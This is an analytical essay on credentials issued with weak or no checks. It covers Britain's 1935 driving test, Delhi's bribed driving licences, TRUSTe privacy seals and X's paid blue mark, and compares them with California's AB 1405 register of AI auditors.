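Stanley said the "real value" of the test was that a man would now have to learn to drive. A man who had been shown only the brake, the accelerator and the gearbox might gradually teach himself to handle a car, but he would not pick up what other drivers expected of him. Stanley described motorists who waved another car past while accelerating, or stopped for a picnic on the most dangerous bend of the road, and put it down to "pure ignorance".

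Prompting applicants to learn is a different benefit from screening, and it can be as large. In the earlier example, 600 of the 1,000 invented applicants were competent. If the prospect of a test makes half of the other 400 learn properly, 800 are competent before they take it. That share, 80%, is almost as high as the 82% that the imperfect test produced among licence holders by screening alone. The same test would then raise the share among licence holders to 92%. The examiner still has to fail some people, because applicants who were sure of passing would have no reason to prepare.

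Stanley made the case for the test and designed its main terms, although histories often credit Leslie Hore-Belisha, who organised it and decided when it would start. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Activities* shows that Hore-Belisha was at the Treasury, answering questions about the petrol tax, while Stanley was taking the bill through committee. Hore-Belisha became transport minister in a reshuffle that summer, shortly before the bill became law.

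### The first tests

Anyone who had held a driving licence before 1 April 1934 was exempt from the test. Everyone else had to pass it, including people who had first taken out a licence after that date and were already driving legally. Commercial Motor's *Those Driving Tests* put the number of people in this group at about 418,000, with about 40,000 more applying each month in spring and early summer. The ministry appointed 250 examiners, each of whom would test up to about 16 people a day. At that rate they could have tested all 418,000 in 105 working days, which suggests that testing was never as impractical as ministers had feared, provided existing drivers were exempt.

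A learner bought a provisional licence for five shillings, displayed an L on the vehicle and drove with a qualified driver beside him. When he felt ready, he paid 7s 6d for a test of about half an hour. There were no test centres, so examiners met candidates at railway stations or parks, according to Fone's *Curious Questions*. Candidates had to reverse, turn in the road, start on a hill, make an emergency stop and show that they knew the Highway Code, the official guide to road conduct. Crashing the gears did not necessarily mean failure. Hore-Belisha told MPs that the regulations required a candidate to show that he could drive safely and considerately (Hansard, *Motor Driving Tests*, 1935). A successful candidate paid another five shillings for the full licence, so becoming a driver now cost 17s 6d, three and a half times the old price.

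Voluntary tests began on 16 March 1935, and the test became compulsory on 1 June. The totals that ministers gave Parliament disprove the first-year pass rate of 63% given by Country Life's columnist Fone and the AA's *Test 90th Anniversary* (2025). The table is calculated from the ministers' answers of May, June and December 1935 and June and December 1936, all printed in Hansard.

| Period | Tests | Failed |
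|---|---|---|
| 16 March to 27 April 1935 | 22,539 | 8% |
| 28 April to 15 June 1935 | 28,173 | 11% |
| 16 June to 30 November 1935 | 116,143 | 17% |
| 1 December 1935 to 30 May 1936 | 150,031 | 22% |
| 31 May to 28 November 1936 | 194,488 | 28% |

Over the period to May 1936, 82% of candidates passed. The failure rate reached 37% by late 1939, which would give a pass rate of 63%, so somebody may have attributed that later pass rate to the first year.

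The steep rise in failures has several possible explanations. Many of the earliest candidates were volunteers who had been driving for up to a year, while later ones were more often beginners. Weak candidates could also try again after a month, so they made up a growing share of those tested. Examiners may also have become stricter. The ministry could not tell these explanations apart because it did not ask candidates how often they had taken the test before.

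Retakes also affect how well a pass distinguishes competent applicants from incompetent ones. In the earlier example, the test passed 90% of competent applicants and 30% of incompetent ones. If everyone gets three attempts and nobody improves between them, nearly all the competent applicants pass, but 66% of the incompetent ones do too, and the ratio of the two pass rates falls from 3 to about 1.5. Retakes don't weaken the test in this way if candidates practise during the month's wait, and having to pay a second fee gives them some reason to practise.

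By May 1936 examiners had conducted 316,886 tests, fewer than the 418,000 people who had needed one when testing began, and new learners had needed tests too. It is unclear what happened to the rest. Some had presumably given up driving, and others could have kept renewing a provisional licence every three months. In the 1934 debate the MP John Parkinson, who doubted that the test would do much good, had warned that the cost might make people lie about how long they had been driving.

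The test posed little threat to existing drivers. A court could order anyone convicted of careless or dangerous driving to pass it before driving again. Stanley expected even opponents of testing to approve of this power. In the Metropolitan Police District, which covered most of London, courts used it on only 27 people in the first year or so, according to Hansard's *Written Answers* (1936).

### Did the roads become safer?

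The Press and Journal's *UK driving test celebrates 80th birthday* repeats a popular claim that deaths fell by 1,000 within a year of the test. Official figures show a fall of 841, from 7,343 in 1934 to 6,502 in 1935. According to figures in Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Topics*, deaths and injuries together fell from 99 to 88 per 1,000 licensed vehicles, after rising every year since 1931.

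The test can explain very little of this. By the end of November 1935 about 142,000 people had passed. If there were still only two million drivers, as Howe had said in 1929, those who had passed were 7% of the total, and most of them had passed only in the second half of the year. Even if they had previously caused an average share of accidents and then caused none after passing, casualties would have fallen by less than 7%, and the recorded fall was 11%. The learner rules may also have helped, but they too applied only to newcomers.

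The speed limit is a better explanation than the test for the fall in deaths. It came into force on 18 March 1935, two days after the first voluntary tests, and applied to every driver at once. Local authorities were also installing pedestrian crossings, particularly in London. The later figures also fit this explanation. The effect of a test should grow each year as tested drivers replace untested ones. Deaths instead fell once and then rose slowly to 6,648 in 1938, although traffic was growing too.

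The war prevents a longer comparison. Examiners stopped testing in September 1939, and road deaths rose to 9,169 in 1941, when drivers had to cope with the blackout. Tests did not resume until November 1946, and people with wartime provisional licences could exchange them for full ones without a test.

To isolate the effect of the test, someone would have had to compare the accidents of tested and untested drivers with similar experience. In June 1935 an MP asked for part of this data, the number of accidents that drivers who had passed were causing. The test had been compulsory for four days, and Hore-Belisha replied that it would be premature to collect the figures (Hansard, 1935).

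### Evidence from newer licensing rules

Modern research gives some support to Stanley's emphasis on the learner stage. Under graduated licensing, new drivers must drive under supervision for a minimum period before they can drive alone, at first with restrictions that often include a ban on driving at night or with several teenage passengers. A Cochrane review by Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011), *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers*, covered 34 studies of 21 such programmes, most of them American. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head fell by a median of about 15% in the first year.

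These studies compared places or periods with different rules, since no government had assigned the rules at random. Some young people also drove less or got their licences later, which is partly what the rules are for, so a fall in crashes per head does not mean that they drove better. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011), a study of American states, found signs of delayed licensing. Under the stronger programmes, 16-year-olds had 26% fewer fatal crashes than with no programme, but 18-year-olds had 12% more. One possible reason is that some teenagers waited until 18, when the restrictions no longer applied, and so began driving alone with less practice.

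There is also some evidence about changing the test itself. In November 2002 Britain added a hazard perception test to its theory examination. Candidates watch film of the road from the driver's seat and respond when they see a danger developing, such as a pedestrian about to step out. *Cohort II* (Wells and colleagues, 2008) surveyed large groups of people who took the practical test between 2001 and 2005 and asked those who passed about their later driving. It compared the accidents of those who qualified before and after the change, allowing for differences such as age and experience. In their first year of driving, those who had taken the new test reported about 11% fewer accidents of the kind it was meant to prevent. These were accidents on public roads, above very low speeds, for which the driver accepted some blame.

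That is much better evidence than the national death figures, though not conclusive. Drivers reported their own accidents, many did not return the questionnaires, and other things may have changed between the earlier and later groups. Everyone in the study also had to pass a practical test, so the result shows what Britain gained by examining one more skill, not whether examining drivers works in general. That skill, noticing danger early, bears more directly on crashes than reversing round a corner. The 1935 examiner could see a little of it in half an hour on the road, but only if a hazard happened to appear. Neither test can measure what Balfour worried about most, because a driver who spots the danger in time may still decide not to slow down.

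## Credentials bought without a check: Delhi driving licences and website trust marks

Delhi had a compulsory road test in 2004, as Britain has had since 1935, but most people who got a driving licence in Delhi never took it. Instead, they paid an agent to deal with the licensing office for them. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, followed 822 applicants through the licensing process and then tested the driving of those who got a licence. Their results show that a licence may be weak evidence of driving ability when applicants can pay to avoid the test.

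### How the experiment worked

Under the official rules, applicants had to be at least 18. They first got a learner's licence by proving their age and address, taking a colour-blindness test and answering 20 multiple-choice questions on road signs and traffic rules. At least 30 days later they could take a road test at their local transport office, and those who passed received a permanent licence. The official fees came to 450 rupees, about $10.

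The International Finance Corporation, an arm of the World Bank, ran and funded the study. Its recruiters approached men outside four of the city's transport offices. They left out women because every woman in a pilot study had dropped out. The researchers assigned the men at random to three groups. Each man in the comparison group received 800 rupees for getting a licence and reporting back. Men in the bonus group could earn another 2,000 rupees, more than a third of a typical participant's monthly pay, by getting the permanent licence within 31 days of the learner's licence. Men in the lesson group received the same 800 rupees and up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons.

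When the men came back with their licences, they took a surprise driving test. The driving school that ran it had given none of the lessons, and its examiners did not know which group each man belonged to. They first asked each man to tell the accelerator from the brake, point out the clutch and describe the gears. Anyone who got one of these questions wrong failed automatically, without a road test.

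| | Comparison | Bonus | Free lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a permanent licence | 39% | 65% | 48% |
| Licence holders who used an agent | 78% | 78% | 59% |
| Licence holders who skipped the official road test | 70% | 64% | 49% |
| Licence holders who automatically failed the surprise test | 61% | 69% | 11% |

In the last two rows, the figures for the bonus and lesson groups are adjusted for small differences between the groups, such as how many of the men had driven a car before.

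The bonus group got licences more often than the comparison group and about 18 days sooner, but not because they learned faster. Among licence holders, 77% of the bonus group said nobody had taught them to drive, compared with 49% of the comparison group.

The gap between failure rates of 61% and 69% is small enough to be chance. The two rates also cover different kinds of men, because the bonus drew in some who would otherwise not have got a licence. Comparing the whole groups is safer, because the researchers formed them at random. Multiplying the first row of the table by the last gives the share of each whole group who got a licence without knowing the basic controls of a car. That share was about 45% in the bonus group, 24% in the comparison group and 5% in the lesson group, so paying people to hurry nearly doubled it.

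### What the agents sold

Almost everyone who got a licence without an agent had taken the official road test at least once, compared with only 12% of those who hired one. In the comparison group, agent users spent about 1,280 rupees in all, more than twice as much as those who got a licence without an agent. Of these agent users, 69% failed the surprise test automatically, compared with 31% of the others.

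Only seven of the 409 licence holders in the study said they had bribed an official directly. The researchers never saw an agent pass money to an official, but they had good reason to suspect it, because agents charged around 600 rupees and saved a customer only about two hours, worth some 80 rupees at the participants' average wage.

To find out what else agents could arrange, the researchers sent six actors to 224 agents with different stories. Every agent who heard that the actor could not drive and had no time to learn offered to get him a licence. The average price was 1,340 rupees, only about 60 more than for an actor who could drive and had all his papers. Missing paperwork was a bigger obstacle. About four in five agents would help somebody without proof of age, but only half would help somebody without proof of address, and they wanted about twice the usual price. Hardly any could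 get a licence before the 30 days were up.

Bertrand and colleagues suggest that officials bent the rules their superiors could not easily check. A supervisor can look in the file for a birth certificate or compare two dates, but cannot tell from it whether the applicant could drive. As a result, the agents removed the one requirement that tested skill and left much of the rest in place. A Delhi applicant who hired an agent faced roughly the same conditions as a British motorist in 1904, who had to be old enough, live in the right district and pay.

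Results on the official test were close to random, so a good driver could not rely on passing it to avoid the agent's fee. The researchers looked at licence holders who had started without an agent and taken the official test. Among those who later passed the surprise test, 65% had got their licence after a single official test and without turning to an agent, compared with 74% of those who later failed it. The ratio of the two figures is about 0.9, where 1 means that a result carries no information about skill. The groups were small and everyone in them eventually got a licence, so the figures do not show that the official test favoured bad drivers, but they give no sign that it favoured good ones.

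The researchers think officials failed people arbitrarily to push them towards agents. They consider laziness an unlikely explanation, because an examiner already sitting in the car needs very little extra effort to notice that the driver cannot change gear.

Oliver Stanley argued in 1934 that the real value of a test was that people would have to learn to drive. In Delhi, people could get a licence without learning. The researchers estimated that learning properly cost about 1,000 rupees in fees and 800 in time, three times as much as using an agent. Lessons also hardly improved a man's chances of getting a licence. Of the men who tried to get one, about 64% succeeded in the lesson group and 59% in the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

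### Limits of the Delhi evidence

The random assignment shows the effects of the bonus and the lessons, but not how many bad drivers an honest licensing office would have kept off the road, because the researchers had no such office to include in the experiment. They also did not track the men's accidents afterwards. Some of those who failed the surprise test may have learned to drive before they drove alone. However, few people would have wanted a licence for any purpose except driving, because Indians did not use it as a main form of identification.

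The study also provides little evidence on whether licence holders drove better or worse than people without a licence, because only 26 of the men with a learner's licence but no permanent one came back for the surprise test. Among those 26, the men from the comparison group failed less often than the licence holders, at 40%, but there were only a handful of them.

The researchers lost track of 13% of the men in the comparison group and 4% of those in the bonus group, perhaps because the bonus gave men a reason to return. This could have exaggerated the difference in how many got licences, but it cannot account for all of it. Even if the missing men in the comparison group had got licences at the bonus group's rate, and none of the missing men in the bonus group had got one, the share with licences would be 45% in the comparison group and 65% in the bonus group.

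The published version of the study, *Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007), has somewhat different figures. In it, over 70% of the bonus group and 48% of the comparison group got a licence, according to Quartz's *Indians bribe their way through driving tests*. In both versions, more people in the bonus group got licences without being able to drive. In the published version, the bonus group was also more likely to make extralegal payments, whereas in the working paper it spent about as much as the comparison group.

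### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Drivers in Delhi needed a licence whether or not they could drive, but privacy seals are optional, so website owners decide whether one is worth buying. In the 2000s the best-known seal came from TRUSTe, an American company that certified websites' privacy practices for a fee.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications*, asked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy. He started with about 515,000 of the most visited websites, which he chose using traffic statistics from an internet service provider, according to the technology columnist Livingston. He then looked up each site's rating from SiteAdvisor, an automated website-testing service. As Edelman explained in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, its robots downloaded software from each site to check for spyware, and typed a new email address into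 each site's forms to see whether spam arrived.

SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so a visitor who chose a site because of its seal more than doubled the risk of landing on a bad one. Trustworthy sites were about 0.45 times as likely to have the seal as untrustworthy ones, whereas the two groups would have been equally likely to have it if seals had been awarded at random.

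Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the people most likely to claim are also the keenest to buy a policy. A famous retailer already has its customers' trust and gains little from a seal. An unknown site that collects visitors' email addresses to sell to spammers may gain a great deal. If the certifier charges both the same fee and looks closely at neither, the unknown site is the more likely customer. Spence's signals work because they are easier for good applicants to get than for bad ones. Here the seal was about equally easy for both to get, and the bad applicants gained more from it.

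The difference in demand does not have to be large. Suppose that 250 of 10,000 websites are untrustworthy, and that a seal is worth its price to 10% of the trustworthy sites and 22% of the untrustworthy ones. With no checks, 975 trustworthy sites and 55 untrustworthy ones buy it, so 5.3% of sealed sites are bad, close to what Edelman found. To get this down to 2.5%, the rate among all sites, the certifier would have to reject 30 of the 55 bad applicants without turning away any good ones. Sealed sites would then be no safer than unsealed ones, and visitors would have a reason to prefer them only if the checks were stricter still.

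TRUSTe disputed the study, replying that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and had in some cases labelled sites untrustworthy too quickly. That may be true, but such mistakes would also affect sites without a seal, so they can't explain the gap unless they were more common on the kinds of site that bought seals. This is possible, because a simple site with no downloads or forms gives SiteAdvisor's robots nothing to flag and may also have little use for a privacy seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only "complex" commercial sites, and the difference remained.

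A better objection is that TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were judging different things. If a company's privacy policy says it will share email addresses and it does, the policy is accurate but customers still get spam. TRUSTe could say that its seal never promised freedom from spam, but visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were making a mistake.

TRUSTe also challenged some of Edelman's examples. It said that two of the companies he named had left the programme, and that a third had appeared on its customer list because of a database error. The correction is fair to those companies, but such an error could also mislead anyone using the list to check whether a seal was genuine.

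The study shows that worse websites were more likely to have a seal, but not that buying a seal made any website worse. The correlation alone is enough reason for visitors not to rely on a seal when deciding whether to hand over an email address.

### What a stricter seal achieved

The Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about businesses, sold a rival seal called BBBOnline. According to the trade publication Datamation, the seal cost between $225 and $5,000 a year, depending on the applicant's revenue. The Bureau evaluated applicants in detail and required them to join a local branch. Of the 284 sites in Edelman's study that displayed the seal, SiteAdvisor rated three (1.1%) as bad.

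This looks much better than TRUSTe's 5.4% and the 2.5% for sites without the TRUSTe seal, but it is based on only three bad sites. If BBBOnline sites had been exactly as risky as the average, about seven of the 284 would have been bad, and three or fewer would have turned up by chance about 7% of the time. Edelman was right to describe the seal's value as positive but limited.

Edelman pointed out that certifiers earn money for each seal they issue and nothing for rejecting an applicant, so strict rules lose them business. But the Better Business Bureau also charged the companies it certified, and its seal attracted fewer bad sites than TRUSTe's. Payment by the applicant therefore does not make a credential worthless by itself. It does give the certifier a reason to be lenient, which researchers later tested with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

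### The checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company once a year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, accused it of skipping the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC (2015) also alleged that the company had misrepresented itself as a non-profit organisation.

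TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, regretted that the company had not lived up to "our own standards" but called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe said the missed checks were less than 10% of the total, the law firm Winston & Strawn reported. That is a much smaller failure than never checking anyone, but visitors could not tell which seals were out of date, so the missed checks reduced the value of all of them.

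TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, less than $200 for each missed check. A careful review of a company's data practices could easily cost more, so TRUSTe may have saved at least as much as it paid. The damage to its reputation was probably a stronger deterrent, since its business depended on being trusted.

The final order, which the FTC approved in March 2015, forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process, its corporate status or which companies take part in its programmes. TRUSTe therefore has to carry out the checks it advertises, but it can advertise weaker ones. The adverse selection that Edelman found could continue even if a certifier described its lax standards accurately, as long as visitors did not read the description.

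### The blue mark on X

The social network Twitter, now X, changed what its blue tick certified but kept the symbol. From 2009 it put the tick beside the names of some public figures and organisations after confirming that the accounts were really theirs. The mark was free, and it did not vouch for the holder's honesty or judgment. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it began to sell the mark to subscribers for about $8 a month. Within days, somebody with a purchased mark posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter suspended sales and restarted them the following month.

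On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first finding that a company had breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. The Commission objected that anyone could pay for the blue mark and its "verified" status "without the company meaningfully verifying who is behind the account", as quoted by PPC Land. This exposed users to scams and impersonation, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026). The fine also covered failures in X's advertising database and in its treatment of researchers who wanted data, so its size does not show how seriously the Commission took the mark alone.

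The Digital Services Act (DSA) does not require platforms to verify users. As the Polish regulator UKE explained in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), X's offence was to suggest that it had verified users when it had not. A badge labelled "subscriber" would presumably have been lawful. Britain's data protection regulator avoids this problem by calling its list a register of fee payers.

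Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, had already defended the paid mark in July 2024, when the Commission published its preliminary findings. She argued that a system open to everyone was better than one that verified only a privileged few. The old system was selective, and many people resented it, but X could have opened verification to everyone and still checked who they were, for instance by charging each applicant for an identity check.

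Musk argued that charging for the mark would make large networks of fake accounts too expensive to run. A fee can do this, since someone who wants marks for 10,000 fake accounts would have to pay $80,000 a month, while an ordinary user pays $8. But it does not stop a fraudster who needs only one account in a bank's name, and for whom the mark may be worth thousands of dollars. The fee could therefore have reduced the number of automated accounts while making the mark more attractive to impostors. To find out whether it did, someone would have to compare the share of impostors among accounts with and without the mark, as Edelman did for websites. The Eli Lilly episode shows that impostors could buy the mark, but not how many did.

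### No information and wrong information

A credential that carries no information makes no difference to a careful person. But if a credential's holders are less reliable than people without it, anyone who trusts it is worse off than if they had ignored it. Whether this is true of a paid credential depends partly on whether people can choose to go without it.

Making a credential compulsory limits adverse selection. When the law requires every motorist to hold a licence, good drivers have to buy one too, so licence holders as a group cannot be much worse than the people who want to drive. The 1903 licence was therefore uninformative about skill, but holding one was not a sign of a worse driver. If a seal is voluntary and reputable companies decide they can manage without it, the remaining buyers may be much worse than average, even though the certifier sells it to anyone who pays.

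The two kinds of failure also hurt different people. An uninformative driving licence endangers pedestrians, who never see it, because it lets an incompetent person drive. Visitors to a website see the seal just as they are deciding whether to trust the site, and a bad seal can change their decision.

Accurate labels would therefore help more with website seals than with driving licences. If visitors knew that a seal showed only payment, they would stop relying on it, and dishonest sites would have little reason to buy it. Printing "untested" on the licences that agents obtained in Delhi would hardly have made other road users safer.

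## California's register of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" without registering and paying an annual fee, but applicants do not have to pass a test. This makes the law the closest AI counterpart to the 1903 driving licence, although it puts many more duties on holders.

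The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology department, must open the register by the same date. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) limits the fee to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The law calls the credential a registration, but it is also a licence in the strict sense because the work is illegal without it.

### Which audits the law covers

A covered AI audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with California law. For example, the state already requires the largest developers of advanced models to publish and follow a framework for managing their models' risks. An outside firm that audited a developer's controls for compliance with that requirement would have to register. It would not have to register to check the developer's compliance with European law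 or to measure how well the developer's model writes code.

The 2025 versions of the bill applied only where a state statute required an independent audit of an AI system, and California had no such statute. Illinois enacted an audit duty for major AI developers in July 2026, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). In California, seven bills had included an audit duty at some stage in the previous two years, but none had become law with the duty still in it, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). A register limited to compulsory audits would therefore have had nothing to regulate. The definition in the enacted law includes voluntary audits.

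The law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, but its ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". Read literally, the ban might stop a company's own staff from auditing its compliance. Legislators probably did not intend this, and the agency can clarify the rule through regulations.

### What applicants must disclose

An applicant gives the agency its business name and contact details, a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits, and a description of itself in up to 500 words. It must also list any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds, but it can register without any. Finally, it must submit a standard operating procedure that refers to any standards it applies and describes the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, though it may black out trade secrets. An auditor that applies no published standards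 and makes no such claims could presumably submit a very short procedure.

The agency publishes this information. The law does not require it to check what applicants write, and lists no grounds for rejecting them. Unlike the 1903 Act, AB 1405 has no "shall grant" clause requiring the authority to approve every application, so the agency may be able to reject one that is incomplete or plainly false. But unless it later writes regulations on competence, it has no obvious way to refuse a truthful applicant who is bad at auditing.

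Disclosure still makes the register more useful than a list of names. A company can compare auditors' methods before hiring one, and a professional body can complain if a firm claims a certificate it never earned. In April 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), proposed requiring auditors to name the issuers of their certificates, to help ensure that the certificates were legitimate. Legislators adopted the requirement but dropped it in August 2026, so the final text provides a weaker check on false certificate claims.

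The agency must state prominently on its website that registration is not a recommendation or endorsement by the state. This is more honest than the "verified" label that X sold. However, auditors must display their registration numbers in all advertising for covered audits, and the law does not require the disclaimer there. A customer who sees "California registered AI auditor no. 127" in an advertisement could easily mistake it for a mark of approval.

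### Duties that come with registration

Most of AB 1405 governs what auditors do after they register. An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the auditee. Reasonable payment for the audit is not by itself a conflict of interest.

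The auditor must give the company it audits a signed report that sets out the scope of the audit, the results and the evidence for them. In the report, the auditor must suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate, and state whether the company has followed its own safety standards within the scope of the audit. The auditor must also list anything within that scope that it did not assess, and any important gaps in the access or evidence it had. This matters because an audit can mislead people by leaving out the part of the system where the problem is. The auditor must keep the report and the supporting documents for at least ten years, but it does not have to publish the report or send it to the agency.

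The law also requires an auditor to assign people who "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" that the audit needs. Britain had a similar rule for drivers before 1904, also without a test. California's rule has some force, because the agency can act against an honest but inept auditor. But the auditor is the first to judge whether its staff are competent, and people who understand little about AI may not realise what they don't know.

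Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available". In April 2025, legislative analysts found no industry consensus on how to conduct an AI audit, according to their analysis reproduced by CalMatters. Until the industry agrees, this rule will require little of auditors.

The agency may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. It could perhaps use this power to require lead auditors to pass an examination, which would make registration much more like the driving test of 1935. But the law does not require it to adopt any such standard.

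### Different rules for accountants

Licensed accountants must also register, but they can meet the rules on reports and conduct by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The Board warned in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping regulation, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

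There is a good reason to treat accountants differently: they already answer to a body that can discipline them. But their licences are evidence that they know accountancy, and an auditor of AI controls may also need to know how a model can fail. The exemption covers all the conduct rules, including any competence standards the agency adds later. If the agency used those standards to require an examination in AI, accountants who followed their own profession's rules would apparently not have to take it. Their professional code does require competence and due care, so an accountant who knew nothing about AI would still break a rule by taking on such an audit.

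### Who would notice a bad audit?

The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of a violation. The law does not provide for routine inspections or for repeating a sample of audits, so an investigation will usually require a complaint.

The audited company is the most obvious one to complain about an auditor, because it sees the report. It has good reason to complain if the auditor reports faults that do not exist. But if the auditor misses a real fault, the company receives a favourable report and may never find out that it is wrong. Complaints from audited companies will therefore tend to identify auditors who are too harsh, but not those who are too lenient.

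An auditor's own employees are better placed to report audit work that was not done. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the firm has broken the rules, the law forbids it to stop them from going to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or to punish them for doing so. Their reports could expose a firm that skips checks to save money, but are less likely to help where nobody at the firm knows enough to recognise a bad audit.

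Members of the public can also report misconduct, but most will never see an audit report. They may learn about a bad audit only after an AI system has harmed someone and the case has reached court. The California Senate Governmental Organization Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) warned that lawyers might call auditors as expert witnesses or sue them alongside the companies they had audited. That prospect gives auditors a reason to be careful, and the ten-year rule means the documents should still exist.

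A crash is visible evidence of bad driving, but an auditor's mistake may stay hidden for years, or for ever if the fault does no damage. This is a serious problem for a scheme that relies on removing bad auditors later. In the earlier invented example, removing 10% of the remaining incompetent licence holders each year raised the competent share from 60% to 72% in five years. If the authority could find and remove only 2% of them each year, the share would reach 62%.

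### AB 1405 and the 1903 Act compared

| | Motor Car Act 1903 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden without the credential | Driving on a public highway | Offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit |
| Duty to accept applicants | Council "shall grant" a licence | No explicit duty, but no grounds for refusal |
| Price | 5 shillings a year | Annual fee, no higher than the cost of the scheme |
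| Who is barred | People under 17 (14 for motorcycles) and disqualified drivers | Nobody |
| Test of skill | None | None, but the agency may add competence standards |
| Number on display | On the car | In advertising |
| Response to misconduct | Courts can fine drivers and endorse or suspend licences | Agency can remove auditors and refer them to the Attorney General |
| Return after a ban | An offence to apply while disqualified | No rule |
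| Working without the credential | An offence | Forbidden, but the law sets no specific penalty |

AB 1405 regulates how people do the work more strictly than the 1903 Act did, but it does less to keep offenders out. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to contest them or fix the problem. This is fair to wrongly accused auditors. But the law sets no period of disqualification, and the register lists businesses, so the people behind a removed firm might be able to register a new one. In 1903 Lord Balfour insisted on "one man one licence" to stop drivers from escaping their records in a similar way.

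An injured pedestrian who remembered a number plate could trace the car, but an auditor's number mainly helps customers, who already know which firm they are dealing with and can look up its entry. Someone harmed by an AI system cannot use the register to find out who audited it, because the law does not require the audited company to name its auditor. Even customers may not learn about complaints, because the agency must keep misconduct reports for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, but does not have to publish them.

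### How the bill changed

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the State Assembly, introduced the bill in February 2025. The Assembly passed it by 62 votes to 4 that June, but the Senate's appropriations committee held it from August 2025 until 13 August 2026. Senators rewrote much of it on 25 August. On 30 August the Senate passed the new version by 29 votes to 10, and the Assembly agreed to it by 60 to 6.

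| | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| Audits covered | Independent audits required by state statute | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law |
| Taking a job with the auditee | Banned for 12 months after the audit | Seeking or accepting a job banned during the audit |
| Auditing a former employer | Banned for 12 months | Banned for 12 months for people who had material involvement in the subject of the audit |
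| Knowingly false statements in reports | Explicitly banned | No explicit ban |
| Power to investigate and remove auditors | None stated | Given to the agency |

The investigation and removal powers are a large improvement over the 2025 version, which had the agency collect complaints and pass them to other departments, with no stated consequences for the auditor. Losing the explicit ban on false statements matters less than it might appear, because auditors must still exercise objective and impartial judgment in reporting their findings.

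The weaker employment rules matter more. Under the 2025 version, an auditor who wanted to work for the auditee had to wait a year, which made it harder for the company to reward a favourable report with a job. Under the enacted law, an auditor can ask the company for a job as soon as the audit is finished. The general independence rule would probably cover a job agreed in advance, but it would be hard to prove that an auditor had merely hoped for one. However, the field has few experts, and a long ban might deter some of them from becoming auditors by limiting where they could work next.

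### What the register may cost

In April 2025 the agency expected to spend between $5 million and $10 million setting up the register, and legislative analysts thought fees might cover the running costs. That August, the California Senate Appropriations Committee reported the same range as an annual cost. The estimate covered computer systems, staff and complaint handling. The final analyses repeated the estimate a year later, although by then the bill also gave the agency power to investigate auditors.

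Nobody knows how many auditors will register. If fees had to cover $5 million a year, 1,000 auditors would pay $5,000 each, and 100 would pay $50,000 each. The agency could charge less if the legislature paid part of the cost. A fee as high as $50,000 would screen auditors by size more than by skill, because a small firm with good auditors would struggle to pay it, while a large firm with no expertise in AI could easily afford it.

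The estimate also weakens the argument that testing auditors would cost too much. An examination would add to the expense, but California already expects to spend millions of dollars on staff and systems to deal with the same auditors. Balfour's argument that no department could examine drivers had the same weakness.

### The argument over standards

Bauer-Kahan compared AI audits with financial audits and said the bill would set minimum standards of transparency, competency and ethics. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said a register would help companies that had never commissioned an AI audit to find an auditor. The AI developer Anthropic supported the bill as a step to "designate AI auditors" and help create an ecosystem of qualified organisations.

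A register can help companies find auditors, but it contributes much less to Anthropic's aim because nobody checks whether the organisations on it are qualified. Legislative staff described the bill inconsistently. In April 2025 the Assembly's appropriations analysts wrote that the scheme involved no "evaluation or endorsement" and was more like a list of auditors who had agreed to follow good practice. Three months later, the California Senate Governmental Organization Committee called those on the same list "qualified auditors". If professional analysts can mistake registration for proof of qualification after reading the bill, customers who have seen only an advertisement are likely to do the same.

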